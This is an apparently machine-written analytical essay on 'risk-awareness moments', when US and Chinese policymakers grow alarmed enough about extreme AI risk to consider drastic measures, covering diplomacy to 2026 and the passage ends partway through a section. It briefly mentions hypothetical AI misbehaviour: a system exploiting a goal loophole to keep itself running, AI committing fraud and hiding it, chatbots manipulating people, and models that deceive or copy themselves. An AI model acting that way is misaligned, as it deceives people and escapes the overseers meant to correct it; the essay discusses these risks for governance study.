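# Risk-awareness moments among policy elites: how they arise, whether they spread between countries, and whether they lead to agreements on AI

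## AI risk, policy elites and US–China talks before 2026

In AI policy, a risk-awareness moment is roughly the point after which a country's policymakers are so worried about extreme harm from AI that drastic measures become possible. The term dates from 2023, and most of the interest in it concerns the United States and China. If officials in Washington become seriously afraid of AI, officials in Beijing might too, and the two governments might then act together. People who expect this can draft an agreement now and wait for officials to become alarmed, while those who don't have to look for protections that work with only one government taking part.

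### Extreme risk and its sources

An extreme risk here means a risk of harm on at least the scale of a global catastrophe. This excludes most of the problems governments usually address in AI policy, such as biased hiring software or faked videos in an election campaign.

Analysts long divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division left out the competitive environment in which people build and use the technology. They called this environment "structure".

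An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. The extreme version is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In testimony to a US Senate committee in 2023, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described a scenario in which someone gives an AI a goal that implies keeping itself running, the goal contains a loophole, and the system is powerful enough to exploit it (collected in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*).

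Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm, even though the system may be working as designed. The standard example is a terrorist who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, a danger that four US senators from both parties named in a 2024 proposal.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018 as an example of competitive pressure. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The crash had at first looked like a plain accident caused by a failure of the car's vision. States can feel the same pressure. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected the United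 States to adopt autonomous weapons if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

Because of competitive pressure, alarm in one government may not be enough to reduce AI risk. When the danger comes from the structure of the competition, a change in one party's behaviour leaves the level of risk roughly the same. A government that slows its own companies may give its rival the lead, and it knows this in advance. Within a country, a regulator can relieve the pressure by binding every company at once, but the United States and China have no higher authority that can do the same for them.

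A car crash is far smaller than a catastrophe. Catastrophic harm from AI was a forecast, and politicians who took it seriously before 2026 often did so without thinking it likely. In Wasil and Durgin's collection, Representative Don Beyer reasoned that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction is too high to ignore.

### Who the policy elites are

Policy elites are the officials, legislators, leaders and close advisers who can set or block a country's policy. In the United States, the most important is the president, who can set AI policy by executive order and cancel a predecessor's order just as quickly. The National Security Council coordinates the agencies from inside the White House. The Commerce Department runs export controls and houses the government's AI testing institute. The National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the State Department all sent people to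 the first official US–China talks on AI, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories.

They do not list the Treasury among those agencies, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced new talks in 2026. The American group changes with the administration and with who has influence over the president, which makes forecasts about "US policy elites" harder to make. Congress matters too, because it can pass laws and narrow what a president can offer. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that members of Congress were seeking tough new limits in 2026 on the chips that companies may sell to China.

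In China, authority runs down from Xi Jinping through the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The committee includes the premier, Li Qiang, the vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, and Cai Qi, who sat beside Xi at the last Biden–Xi meeting and was rumoured in 2026 to be a possible head of China's delegation on AI. The ministries rank below them. According to Camp and Bachman, those that joined the first talks were foreign affairs, science and technology, industry and information technology, the state planning commission, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet. The party's own foreign affairs office also sent people.

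Some of the scientists who advise these bodies have been blunt about the risks of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, names Xue Lan, Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. China's main cybersecurity standards committee had already required companies in 2024 to treat with caution any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself.

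Outsiders can't easily see how much such advisers influence the Politburo. Wasil and Durgin used only public statements and searched for ones that acknowledge extreme risk. MIRI likewise gathered the signals it found promising. Both collections are good evidence that the idea of catastrophe from AI had reached people near power in each country by 2024 or 2025, but they don't show how many of those people believed it, or how strongly.

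This section focuses on the United States and China, rather than Britain or France, mainly because American and Chinese companies lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A dangerous system is therefore more likely to appear in one of these two countries than elsewhere. Wasil and Durgin cite figures showing that the two already led in talent in 2022, when 28 percent of the world's top AI researchers came from the United States and 26 percent from China. They are also rivals, so each has a particular reason to fear the other getting ahead. Other countries could write a treaty without them but would have no good way to make either one join. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, went further in May 2026 and asserted that only China and the United States have the capacity to lead the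 world to an effective framework. A Chinese think tank has its own reasons to favor that conclusion, but the narrower claim that these two countries could block a framework seems right.

### Official contacts up to the end of 2025

The United States and China were among the 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and it names both misuse and problems of control. It does not mention competition between states, the source of risk that the United States and China, as the two largest signatories, were best placed to reduce.

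The Declaration's commitments are light. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies, which might differ from country to country, and to meet again. They did not agree to limit any model or to allow inspections. The UK Government, which hosted the summit, called this "a landmark agreement" in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Camp and Bachman's more modest reading is more useful here. They see China's signature as an early sign that it was willing to engage on AI safety at all. The signature is weak evidence of alarm, since a text that 28 governments can sign in two days probably requires little of any of them.

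Later that month Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. At the United Nations, China was among 123 co-sponsors of an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024, and in July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on closing the gap between rich and poor countries. But China declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of military AI, which the United States had proposed and 55 countries came to endorse.

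Given that refusal, the next step was something of a surprise. On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China published the same commitment in two accounts. The foreign ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), also has a line about promoting AI for good but doesn't mention risks from AI systems. A few hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) added that the presidents had affirmed the need to deal with such risks. The omission is weak evidence of a disagreement because the ministry corrected it so quickly, but the nuclear commitment was evidently the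 part that both sides wanted on the record.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the United States and China had never made this statement before and had been unable to make it at Woodside a year earlier. He also said that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI. The statement addressed a longer-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might fail to reach a common view on anything in this area.

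The American half of the commitment was not new either. The United States had made it with Britain and France in 2022, and China joined in Lima. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the result was a mutual declaration, not a formal agreement. Each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge, and neither made its own restraint depend on the other's. Their diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Lima therefore shows that the two governments could say the same thing about a catastrophic use of AI when neither had to give anything up, but not what they would do if safety required a concession.

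When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would uphold the agreement, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not." A freeze followed, although its starting date is debatable. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an article from the newsletter of Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China, reports two years without formal talks on AI risk, from Geneva in May 2024 to the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. By that count, the freeze began under Biden, whose officials raised AI with Xi again but never held a second round of talks.

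The American attitude changed in 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office on 20 January, the first step in a retreat that China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* traces through the year. The same month, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model, and talk in Washington turned further towards winning a race. At a summit in Paris on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). China signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain declined (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). Vance's speech is better evidence of American views on extreme risk than the refusal to sign, because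 the declaration was about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes, the two countries stayed out for very different reasons. By June the US AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by December the international network of such institutes had also dropped "safety" from its name.

Chinese leaders, meanwhile, were speaking more freely about danger. At Davos, the day after Trump's inauguration, Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious threat that everyone ignores. In July Li Qiang asked for a global framework on AI "as soon as possible". Most of the official warnings in 2025 came from Beijing, which is hard to square with the idea that alarm starts in Washington and spreads to China. The warnings also suited China's interests. American chip controls gave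 it good reason to deplore unrestrained competition, and the framework it wanted would sit under the United Nations, an arrangement that American officials had long been wary of.

The United States and China also discuss AI through unofficial channels. Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks between outside experts Track 2, and meetings that mix the two Track 1.5. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between the two countries from 2022 to the spring of 2024, two of them specifically on the safety of frontier models. A long-running series between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has produced a shared glossary of AI terms. Camp and Bachman thought such meetings could serve as a stopgap if official talks lapsed, but noted that they are not binding and that most participants came from foreign policy or the military, with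 too few engineers.

### Where the term came from

The idea of a risk-awareness moment predates most of the events recorded here. In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, was working on the report that became *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*. He had in mind a demanding agreement, which he called CHARTS, under which the United States and China would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that its makers could not control, and would accept intrusive checks on their compliance.

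No government in 2023 was close to accepting that. But whether the agreement was worth any work depended less on opinion in 2023 than on whether opinion would shift, among whom, and how soon. People who worried about AI already spoke of "warning shots", harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe that show a larger danger to be real. That term assumes that opinion shifts because something goes wrong. In *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, Guest (2023) wanted a name for the shift that left the cause open, because a book or a change in the social mood might have the same effect as an accident. The name also had to leave open whether worry would arrive suddenly or build up slowly. A colleague, Zach Stein-Perlman, suggested "risk awareness moment".

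Guest said the blog post was written quickly and without Rethink Priorities' usual checking. Guest regretted that its historical examples were mostly American and asked readers for cases from countries such as China. The larger report also left questions about timing unanswered. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre, *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS*, set out to forecast whether such a moment, and then an agreement, could come while an agreement could still do much to reduce the risk of extinction.

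## What counts as a risk-awareness moment

Forecasting a risk-awareness moment, and checking the forecast afterwards, requires a definition that two people would apply to the same country in the same way. Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines one as "a point in time, after which concern about extreme risks from AI" has risen so far "among the relevant audiences that extreme measures" against those risks "become possible, though not inevitable".

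### The parts of the definition

A risk-awareness moment is the point at which the number of worried people crosses a threshold. In one of Guest's imagined scenarios, an autonomous weapon kills civilians against its commander's wishes, other AI systems commit financial fraud and hide it, and chatbots manipulate people in ways their operators never intended. Each case worries another part of the audience, until enough people are worried. None of these events is the moment, although people would probably attribute it to the last one.

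The relevant audience depends on the measure. An agreement between AI companies might need only the companies' leaders to be worried, while national regulation needs people in government and perhaps the public to be worried. A country can therefore have had a risk-awareness moment for one measure but not for another. The relevant audience varies even within the policy elites. A US president can sign an executive order after persuading only a few advisers, while a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

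The concern has to be about an extreme risk, but it doesn't have to be well founded. Guest's example is a mistaken belief that accidents with autonomous weapons would themselves cause a global catastrophe. A government that held this belief could have a real risk-awareness moment and pass severe measures that did nothing about other dangers.

In the blog post, a measure is extreme if it was unthinkable before the moment, very burdensome, or both. One example of an unthinkable measure is the pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 that an open letter had just called for in 2023. Monitoring exactly what companies do with their largest computing clusters would be very burdensome, because it would be expensive and could expose secrets to spies. Guest was thinking mainly of costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and only of burdens that people would recognise as such before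 the moment.

Guest's longer report on agreements words this differently, describing extreme measures as "both" the unthinkable ones and the burdensome ones. That could mean that either quality is enough, or that a measure needs both. The ambiguity doesn't affect CHARTS, the agreement Guest had in mind, because it is both unthinkable and burdensome, but it matters for lesser measures. A government that only declared AI a threat to human survival would be taking an unthinkable step with almost no burden. One that spent ten billion dollars on guarding its data centres would be taking a burdensome step that surprised nobody. Each step counts only on the looser reading. That reading fits the blog post's plain wording and is the better one to adopt, but an unthinkable step with little burden is weak evidence of fear, so burden deserves more weight when judging whether a moment has happened.

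The definition ends with the words "though not inevitable", so a risk-awareness moment may not lead to action. Guest lists three reasons why a government that fully understood the danger might still not do enough. It may be unable to put adequate measures in place in time, it may decide that the benefits of AI justify the risk, or it may fail to reach a deal with a rival it doesn't trust.

### Warning shots, fire alarms and focusing events

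People who worry about AI already had several terms for events that change minds. The EA Forum wiki entry *Warning shot* reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of extinction by making people more worried about future catastrophes. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) repeats this definition but cautions that writers use all such terms inconsistently. Most writers also count less harmful events.

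*What are the most plausible AI Safety warning shot scenarios?* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) instead defines a warning shot as an event that changes the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI. One reply called this a high bar, since COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about worse pandemics. Kokotajlo's definition is the closest to Guest's, because both depend on what people come to believe. But Kokotajlo counts how many sceptics change their minds, while Guest looks at what has become politically possible. These can differ, because a government may act if the few people who matter are frightened, even when most sceptics are unmoved.

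A warning shot is usually an event, while a risk-awareness moment is a change in the political situation that an event may or may not cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives one reason it may not. The paper models rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. Each rival chooses between leading and following. The model assumes that a disaster hurts the leader and the follower equally, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the damage makes both choices look worse by the same amount. The rivals' preference between the two doesn't change, and they keep racing even though all of them are more alarmed. The exception is a warning shot severe enough to make regulators change the incentives, for instance by making developers liable for harm. The result depends on the assumption of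 equal damage, which might not hold if the leader would also take the blame.

A fire alarm solves a different problem, which is that people often don't react to signs of danger when others around them seem calm. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2017) opens with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 percent of the time. Each person looked to the others to see whether to worry, and saw people who were also trying to look calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. An alarm ends it because everyone hears the bell and knows that everyone else hears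 it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky points out that this works even though a ringing bell is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door.

Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no fire alarm, because people could dispute every sign short of the finished system. Even if he is right, a risk-awareness moment could still happen. Officials can pass a costly law while still disagreeing about how near the danger is, as long as enough of the people whose support it needs are sufficiently worried.

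The term "focusing event" comes from political science, where John Kingdon coined it in 1984 for the push that a problem needs before people in government attend to it. The push could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, has argued that this definition was too broad. His narrower one covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, that do harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn about at virtually the same time. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) apply Birkland's definition to COVID-19 in *During Disaster* and conclude that the pandemic does not meet it, because it came on slowly, experts had expected something like it, and it was not confined to one area.

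The biggest difference between Birkland's focusing events and Guest's risk-awareness moments is that everyone must learn of a focusing event at once. A classified test result that frightened a president and six advisers could produce a risk-awareness moment, but it would not be a focusing event. Not every focusing event opens the way to drastic measures, either. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States get lawmakers' attention but seldom change policy.

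### Why Guest wanted a new term

Guest chose the new term mainly because it leaves open both the cause of the concern and its pace. Besides accidents, the causes imagined in the blog post include terrorists with swarms of drones, politicians who describe the risk compellingly, a run of films as affecting as the nuclear-war film *The Day After*, and a steady stream of impressive research results. Guest concedes that the existing term "warning sign" is just as open about causes. That openness is useful if warning shots turn out to be scarce, and Joseph Carlsmith considers it possible that they will in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith sees reasons to expect fewer of them as frontier systems gain strategic ability, whether or not the systems have become safe.

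A stronger reason for a new term is that "risk-awareness moment" leaves open how quickly opinion changes. Guest thought opinion might change all at once, as "warning shot" suggests, in lumps as several events each convince some people, or smoothly with no event to point to. *Warning shots*, a 2026 post from the newsletter The Real AI, supports the gradual version. It reports that concern has grown for more than 15 years, and very fast since the start of 2026, without a catastrophe. That is one person's impression. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that argues for halting frontier AI development, warns that if things get worse slowly, people may instead get used to each new normal.

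This openness about pace is in some tension with the word "moment". If concern rises smoothly, extreme measures still become possible at some point, but nothing marks that point, so people living through it have no particular reason to notice.

Guest also mentions a smaller advantage of the term "risk-awareness moment". Writers sometimes describe a warning shot that changed few minds as "failed", but a risk-awareness moment can't fail in that sense, because the term applies only once minds have changed.

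### Four hard cases

Suppose a country's leaders come to believe AI could cause a catastrophe but say nothing in public, perhaps because they don't want to spur a rival into moving faster. This can still be a risk-awareness moment under Guest's definition, which depends on whether the leaders could take extreme measures. A single ruler who fears AI could order such a measure immediately, so the moment has happened. But if all ten members of a cabinet are frightened and each thinks the other nine are calm, they are in the position of the students in the smoky room. Nobody will propose a measure that might look hysterical, so extreme measures are not yet possible even though concern is high. The moment comes when the ministers learn that the others are frightened too, which might take one frank meeting.

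Next, suppose that a country's officials are terrified of AI-run cyberattacks but give no thought to loss of control. The country has not had a risk-awareness moment about loss of control, but it has had one about catastrophic misuse if the officials fear something on the scale of power and water failing across whole continents, not just larger ransom payments. So we need to name the risk before asking whether a country has had a moment. Guest similarly argues that the public might become alarmed about AI in nuclear weapons systems without worrying about an AGI that pursues its own goals, and that worry about the first would not necessarily make measures against the second possible.

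The two fears can lead to opposite policies. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* expects that after a serious cyberattack most of the hostility towards AI would turn into demand for AI defences, because the skills that help attackers also help defenders. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* describes a similar reaction to a plague that a terrorist designs with AI, with companies insisting that they must hurry to build a better AI for fighting pandemics. Both texts come from people who want AI development to stop and so have a motive to argue that ordinary alarm won't be enough, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their views. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* cites France before 1940, which took the German threat seriously and built a line of forts that the German army drove around. In 2026 *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, whose author admits to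 having a stake in the matter, complained that a new AI model had caught policymakers' attention but that they were "still worried about the wrong risks".

In the third case, a government takes a drastic step for reasons of trade. Say it bans foreign AI models from its market to protect its own AI industry, at great cost to the businesses that use them. The ban is burdensome enough to be an extreme measure, but fear of catastrophe didn't produce it, so there has been no risk-awareness moment. Motives are rarely this clear in practice. Guest treated the American export controls on chips as a sign that US officials were becoming willing to take extreme measures against at least some threats, because worry about the Chinese military had motivated the controls. That seems generous, since fear of a rival's army is different from fear of a global catastrophe, and a government that felt only the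 first would want its own companies to go faster. A rough test is to see whom the measure burdens. Rivalry can explain a measure that burdens only foreigners, but usually not one that slows the country's own leading companies.

Finally, Guest sets no minimum duration, so concern that is intense for six months and then fades might still count. The phrase "after which" could suggest that concern has to stay high, but on a strict reading, nobody could declare a moment until years had passed. Concern also normally fades. Anthony Downs described a pattern in 1972 in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. DeLeo and colleagues likewise describe windows for new policy as short, lasting roughly as long as the public and the media focus on a disaster and the recovery from it.

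This seems best described as a moment that happened and then ended. Its usefulness depends on the policy being sought. Six months is plenty of time to issue an executive order but probably too little to conclude a treaty. A short moment can also produce a lasting law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, and the resulting Oil Pollution Act of 1990 remained law after most people had stopped thinking about the spill.

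### Whether anyone can observe "possible"

The main objection to the definition, which applies to all four cases, is that nobody can observe whether a measure is possible. If a government bans dangerous training runs, then the ban was possible. If it doesn't, perhaps there was no moment, or perhaps there was one and the government held back because it distrusted its rival or hoped for the benefits. An outside observer can't tell which. Because Guest says that action is "not inevitable", no amount of inaction can prove that a moment didn't happen. Guest's forecast that a Chinese moment would follow an American one has the same weakness. Without agreed signs of a moment, two people could watch the same events in Beijing and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

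Hindsight settles the cases where a government acted, but it also makes the signs look clearer than they were. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that such a reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that people living through events can't tell which signs matter. Birkland similarly called the events he studied "potential" focusing events, because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

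Hindsight can also hide a moment that did occur. Elmore observes in *Overton window shift amnesia* that people forget how they used to think once an unthinkable idea has become normal, and gives gay marriage in the United States as an example. An official who supported licences for large AI models in 2026 may sincerely remember always having thought them reasonable. If everyone's memory adjusts this way, a measure that was extreme when it passed will look ordinary a few years later, and historians will miss the moment.

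The objection is right that the definition can't be used to measure risk-awareness moments, but the idea is still useful. People often make sensible judgements about what a government could have done, using drafts, votes, budgets and memoirs. A bill that loses by three votes, for example, is good evidence that a measure was possible. They can also look for policies that were discussed but never adopted, since discussion leaves a record too. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* describes pauses and limits on deployment as policies that may become "discussable" only after a concrete incident. The idea may also become easier to study, as "focusing event" did. Kingdon's original idea was about as loose as Guest's, but researchers could study it systematically once Birkland had tied it to features they could check.

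### Signs to look for

Researchers can do the same for risk-awareness moments by choosing signs that an outsider can check in any country. The five signs below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding for a government.

| Sign | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' words | A minister mentions AI risk at a summit abroad | The top leader names a particular catastrophe, repeats the warning at home and links it to a measure |
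| Money and staff | A larger budget for an existing office | A new body with its own experts and access to the leader, or senior people moved from other urgent work |
| Binding rules | Voluntary promises or yearly reports | A legal power to stop a training run or a release, and a case in which officials used it |
| Costs accepted | Losses that fall on foreign companies | Delays or losses for the country's own leading companies or armed forces |
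| Offers to rivals | A joint statement about what both sides already do | An offer to accept limits and inspections at home, or to give the rival some benefit in return for joining an agreement |

Words are the easiest of these to count. DeLeo and colleagues measured the attention that Congress paid to diseases such as Ebola and COVID-19 by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record*, the record of what members say on the floor. Such counts measure attention, which can rise without fear. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* comes closer to measuring risk awareness. It sorts members of Congress into levels by what they say publicly about AI risk, and finds only about three at Level 3. But even a well-graded statement is easy to make, and a leader may have reasons to exaggerate or hide a danger.

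New funding and laws can also be misleading signs. DeLeo and colleagues warn that many laws passed after a disaster do little more than send extra funds to existing programmes, so a new law on its own doesn't show that a government has learned anything. Its measures also have to match the severity of the feared risk. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that someone who really believed everyone was going to die would hardly stop at a bill asking AI companies for annual reports, and that listeners notice the mismatch. A frightened legislator may propose a mild bill because nothing stronger would pass, but in that case extreme measures are not yet possible, and the country has not had a risk-awareness moment.

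Sacrifices and offers are harder to fake, so they deserve the most weight. By this standard, the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is weak evidence.

Before anything dramatic happens, users of the list should write down which risk is in question and which measures currently seem unthinkable in the country. This protects against the forgetting that Elmore describes. They should compare the country with itself a year earlier, because some governments talk about danger constantly and others hardly at all. A reasonable rule is to declare a moment only when there is strong evidence of at least one of the last three signs and some evidence that fear of an extreme risk was the reason. Six months after declaring a moment, they should check whether it has ended.

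In one invented country, the president says on television that AI could kill everyone, doubles the budget of the national testing institute and signs a law that requires yearly safety reports. In another, the government makes no speeches about AI, but it orders its two largest companies to get permission before big training runs, turns one of them down, and accepts a year's delay to a military project while engineers check whether they can shut the system off. The second country is much more likely to have had a risk-awareness moment, even though the first would probably get more news coverage. An outsider would still want a leaked memo or a candid official to confirm that the second government's motive was safety and not, say, a quarrel with the companies' owners. A very secretive government could have a risk-awareness moment without showing any of the five signs, so a country like that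 should be classed as "unknown".

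## How policy elites come to take a danger seriously

A frightening event is the most familiar way for officials to become worried about a danger, but advisers, colleagues, books and films can also worry them. These influences usually combine. For example, an accident gives experts a reason to ask a minister for a meeting, and a minister who has already read about the danger will interpret the accident differently from one who hasn't.

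### Events, and the policies that wait for them

In the simplest case, an AI system causes harm or does something startling, journalists cover it, and officials come under pressure to respond. Few have time to invent a policy, so they tend to take up a proposal that someone drafted years earlier.

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (2013, first published in 1984) explains why the proposal often exists before the event. It builds on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice move largely independently of one another. The passages on the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* page describe people who argue for a solution because it would protect their job or expand their unit, not because a particular problem calls for it.

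Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates Kingdon's division of policymaking into three "streams". The problem stream is the recognition that a situation needs policymakers' attention, which may come from a major event or from public complaints about an existing programme. The policy stream consists of proposals, the strongest of which are well thought out and easy to implement. The politics stream is the political environment, including elections. Because the streams run separately, officials can agree that AI is dangerous while nobody has a workable proposal, and a good proposal can be ignored because nobody in power wants it.

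Major change becomes possible during what Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe as a "window of opportunity", when people are paying close attention to a problem, a viable solution exists, and policymakers have the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Most windows close before anyone can use them, because attention shifts to a different problem. Advocates who start drafting a solution only after an event has drawn attention to the problem are therefore probably too late. Even a finished draft needs what Kingdon calls "softening up". Specialists float an idea in speeches, bills and papers, amend it after criticism and float it again, often for years, until it no longer seems strange.

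American law on oil spills is a good example. On 24 March 1989, the captain of the *Exxon Valdez* radioed that the tanker was aground in Alaska and leaking oil (E&E News, *30 years later, Exxon Valdez's legacy still gushes*). That put oil spills at the top of the problem stream. The policy stream already contained provisions for controlling coastal spills, which had languished for decades in a few industry-friendly congressional subcommittees, according to *Coastal Oil Pollution* (Kurtz 2004). The politics was favourable too, since Democrats, Republicans, the industry and environmental groups all agreed that the country needed a law.

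Even so, the Oil Pollution Act took 18 months to pass (Mulkern 2010, *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?*). Attention could easily have moved on in that time, but further spills from ships and pipelines probably helped to sustain it. The US ocean agency NOAA counts another 8 million gallons spilled along the coast between the summers of 1989 and 1990. Kurtz also warns against crediting the *Exxon Valdez* alone, because a crisis combines with other factors that can help or hinder change. When Mulkern was writing in August 2010, a much larger spill in the Gulf of Mexico had not produced the same agreement, and Congress was struggling to respond.

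*The Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, an article on the law of that name, presents it as part of a regular pattern in which disasters lead to laws. Toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, prompted the Superfund law on cleaning up contaminated land, and the deadly gas leak at Bhopal, in India, led to an American law on telling communities about dangerous chemicals. The Bhopal case is encouraging for people who hope that AI accidents will change policy, because Congress reacted to a disaster on another continent. But these examples don't show how often disasters lead to laws, because they leave out the disasters after which Congress did nothing.

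Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents more systematically. Most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their policy area. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise, often with some trying to expand the issue and others trying to contain it. The outcome depends partly on who is already organised when the event happens.

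After an AI accident, the company responsible would have a strong incentive to call it a fault in one product, while safety campaigners would call it a sign of what all such systems might do. The company would start with more money, more lobbyists and most of the technical evidence. Officials who accepted its account might order a repair and consider the problem solved.

An event also doesn't determine which policy governments adopt in response. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American leaders were badly frightened. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill to produce more scientists and engineers, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had roughly tripled. The leaders were afraid of falling behind, and their response sped up the country's scientific and technical work.

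### Advisers, colleagues and cascades

Few officials can judge for themselves whether an AI system might escape control. They have to decide whom to believe, so a briefing from a scientist they trust is one of the most direct ways to change their minds. A briefing can take place without a disaster to prompt it, and it can include secret test results. It also lets officials ask questions that would look foolish in public.

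The drawback of private briefings is that legislators don't see each other change their minds. Those who are worried may each think the others are calm until one of them speaks up.

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* lists social cascades as a possible cause of such a moment, an idea Guest took from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, each person's decision to speak depends on how many others have already spoken. This is mainly because people may infer that their colleagues know something, or may already agree privately but wait until speaking no longer threatens their reputation.

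An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on riots shows how sensitive this process can be. Suppose one of ten legislators will warn about AI whatever the others do. A second will do so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speech prompts the second, which prompts the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the second legislator waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. The two groups hold almost the same opinions, yet a risk-awareness moment would seem far more likely in the first than in the second.

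This helps explain why such moments are hard to forecast, even with a good survey of what officials think. A forecaster would also need to know how many colleagues each official is waiting for, and the officials may not know that themselves.

Cascades also make agreement look better informed than it is. If nine legislators have warned of a catastrophe, the tenth may treat their warnings as nine independent judgements, although all nine may have relied on the same briefing. A mistaken briefing could spread in the same way. Calm can spread too, as it did among the students in the smoky room.

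Concern can also build more slowly, without anyone obviously raising it first. Guest gives the example of climate change, where activists, scientific reports and extreme weather all contributed over many years. Guest thought the worry about disinformation after 2016 was mostly confined to elites and came partly from investigative reporting on Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had used Facebook data in political campaigns. Guest was unsure whether to count this as a risk-awareness moment, because it was hard to point to any extreme policy that followed.

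### Books, films and open letters

Stories can show officials how a harm would happen, which a statistical estimate doesn't. One commenter replying to *Warning shots* argues that a warning has to be visceral but doesn't have to be real. The commenter recommends concrete scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of AI development getting out of control, and *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people.

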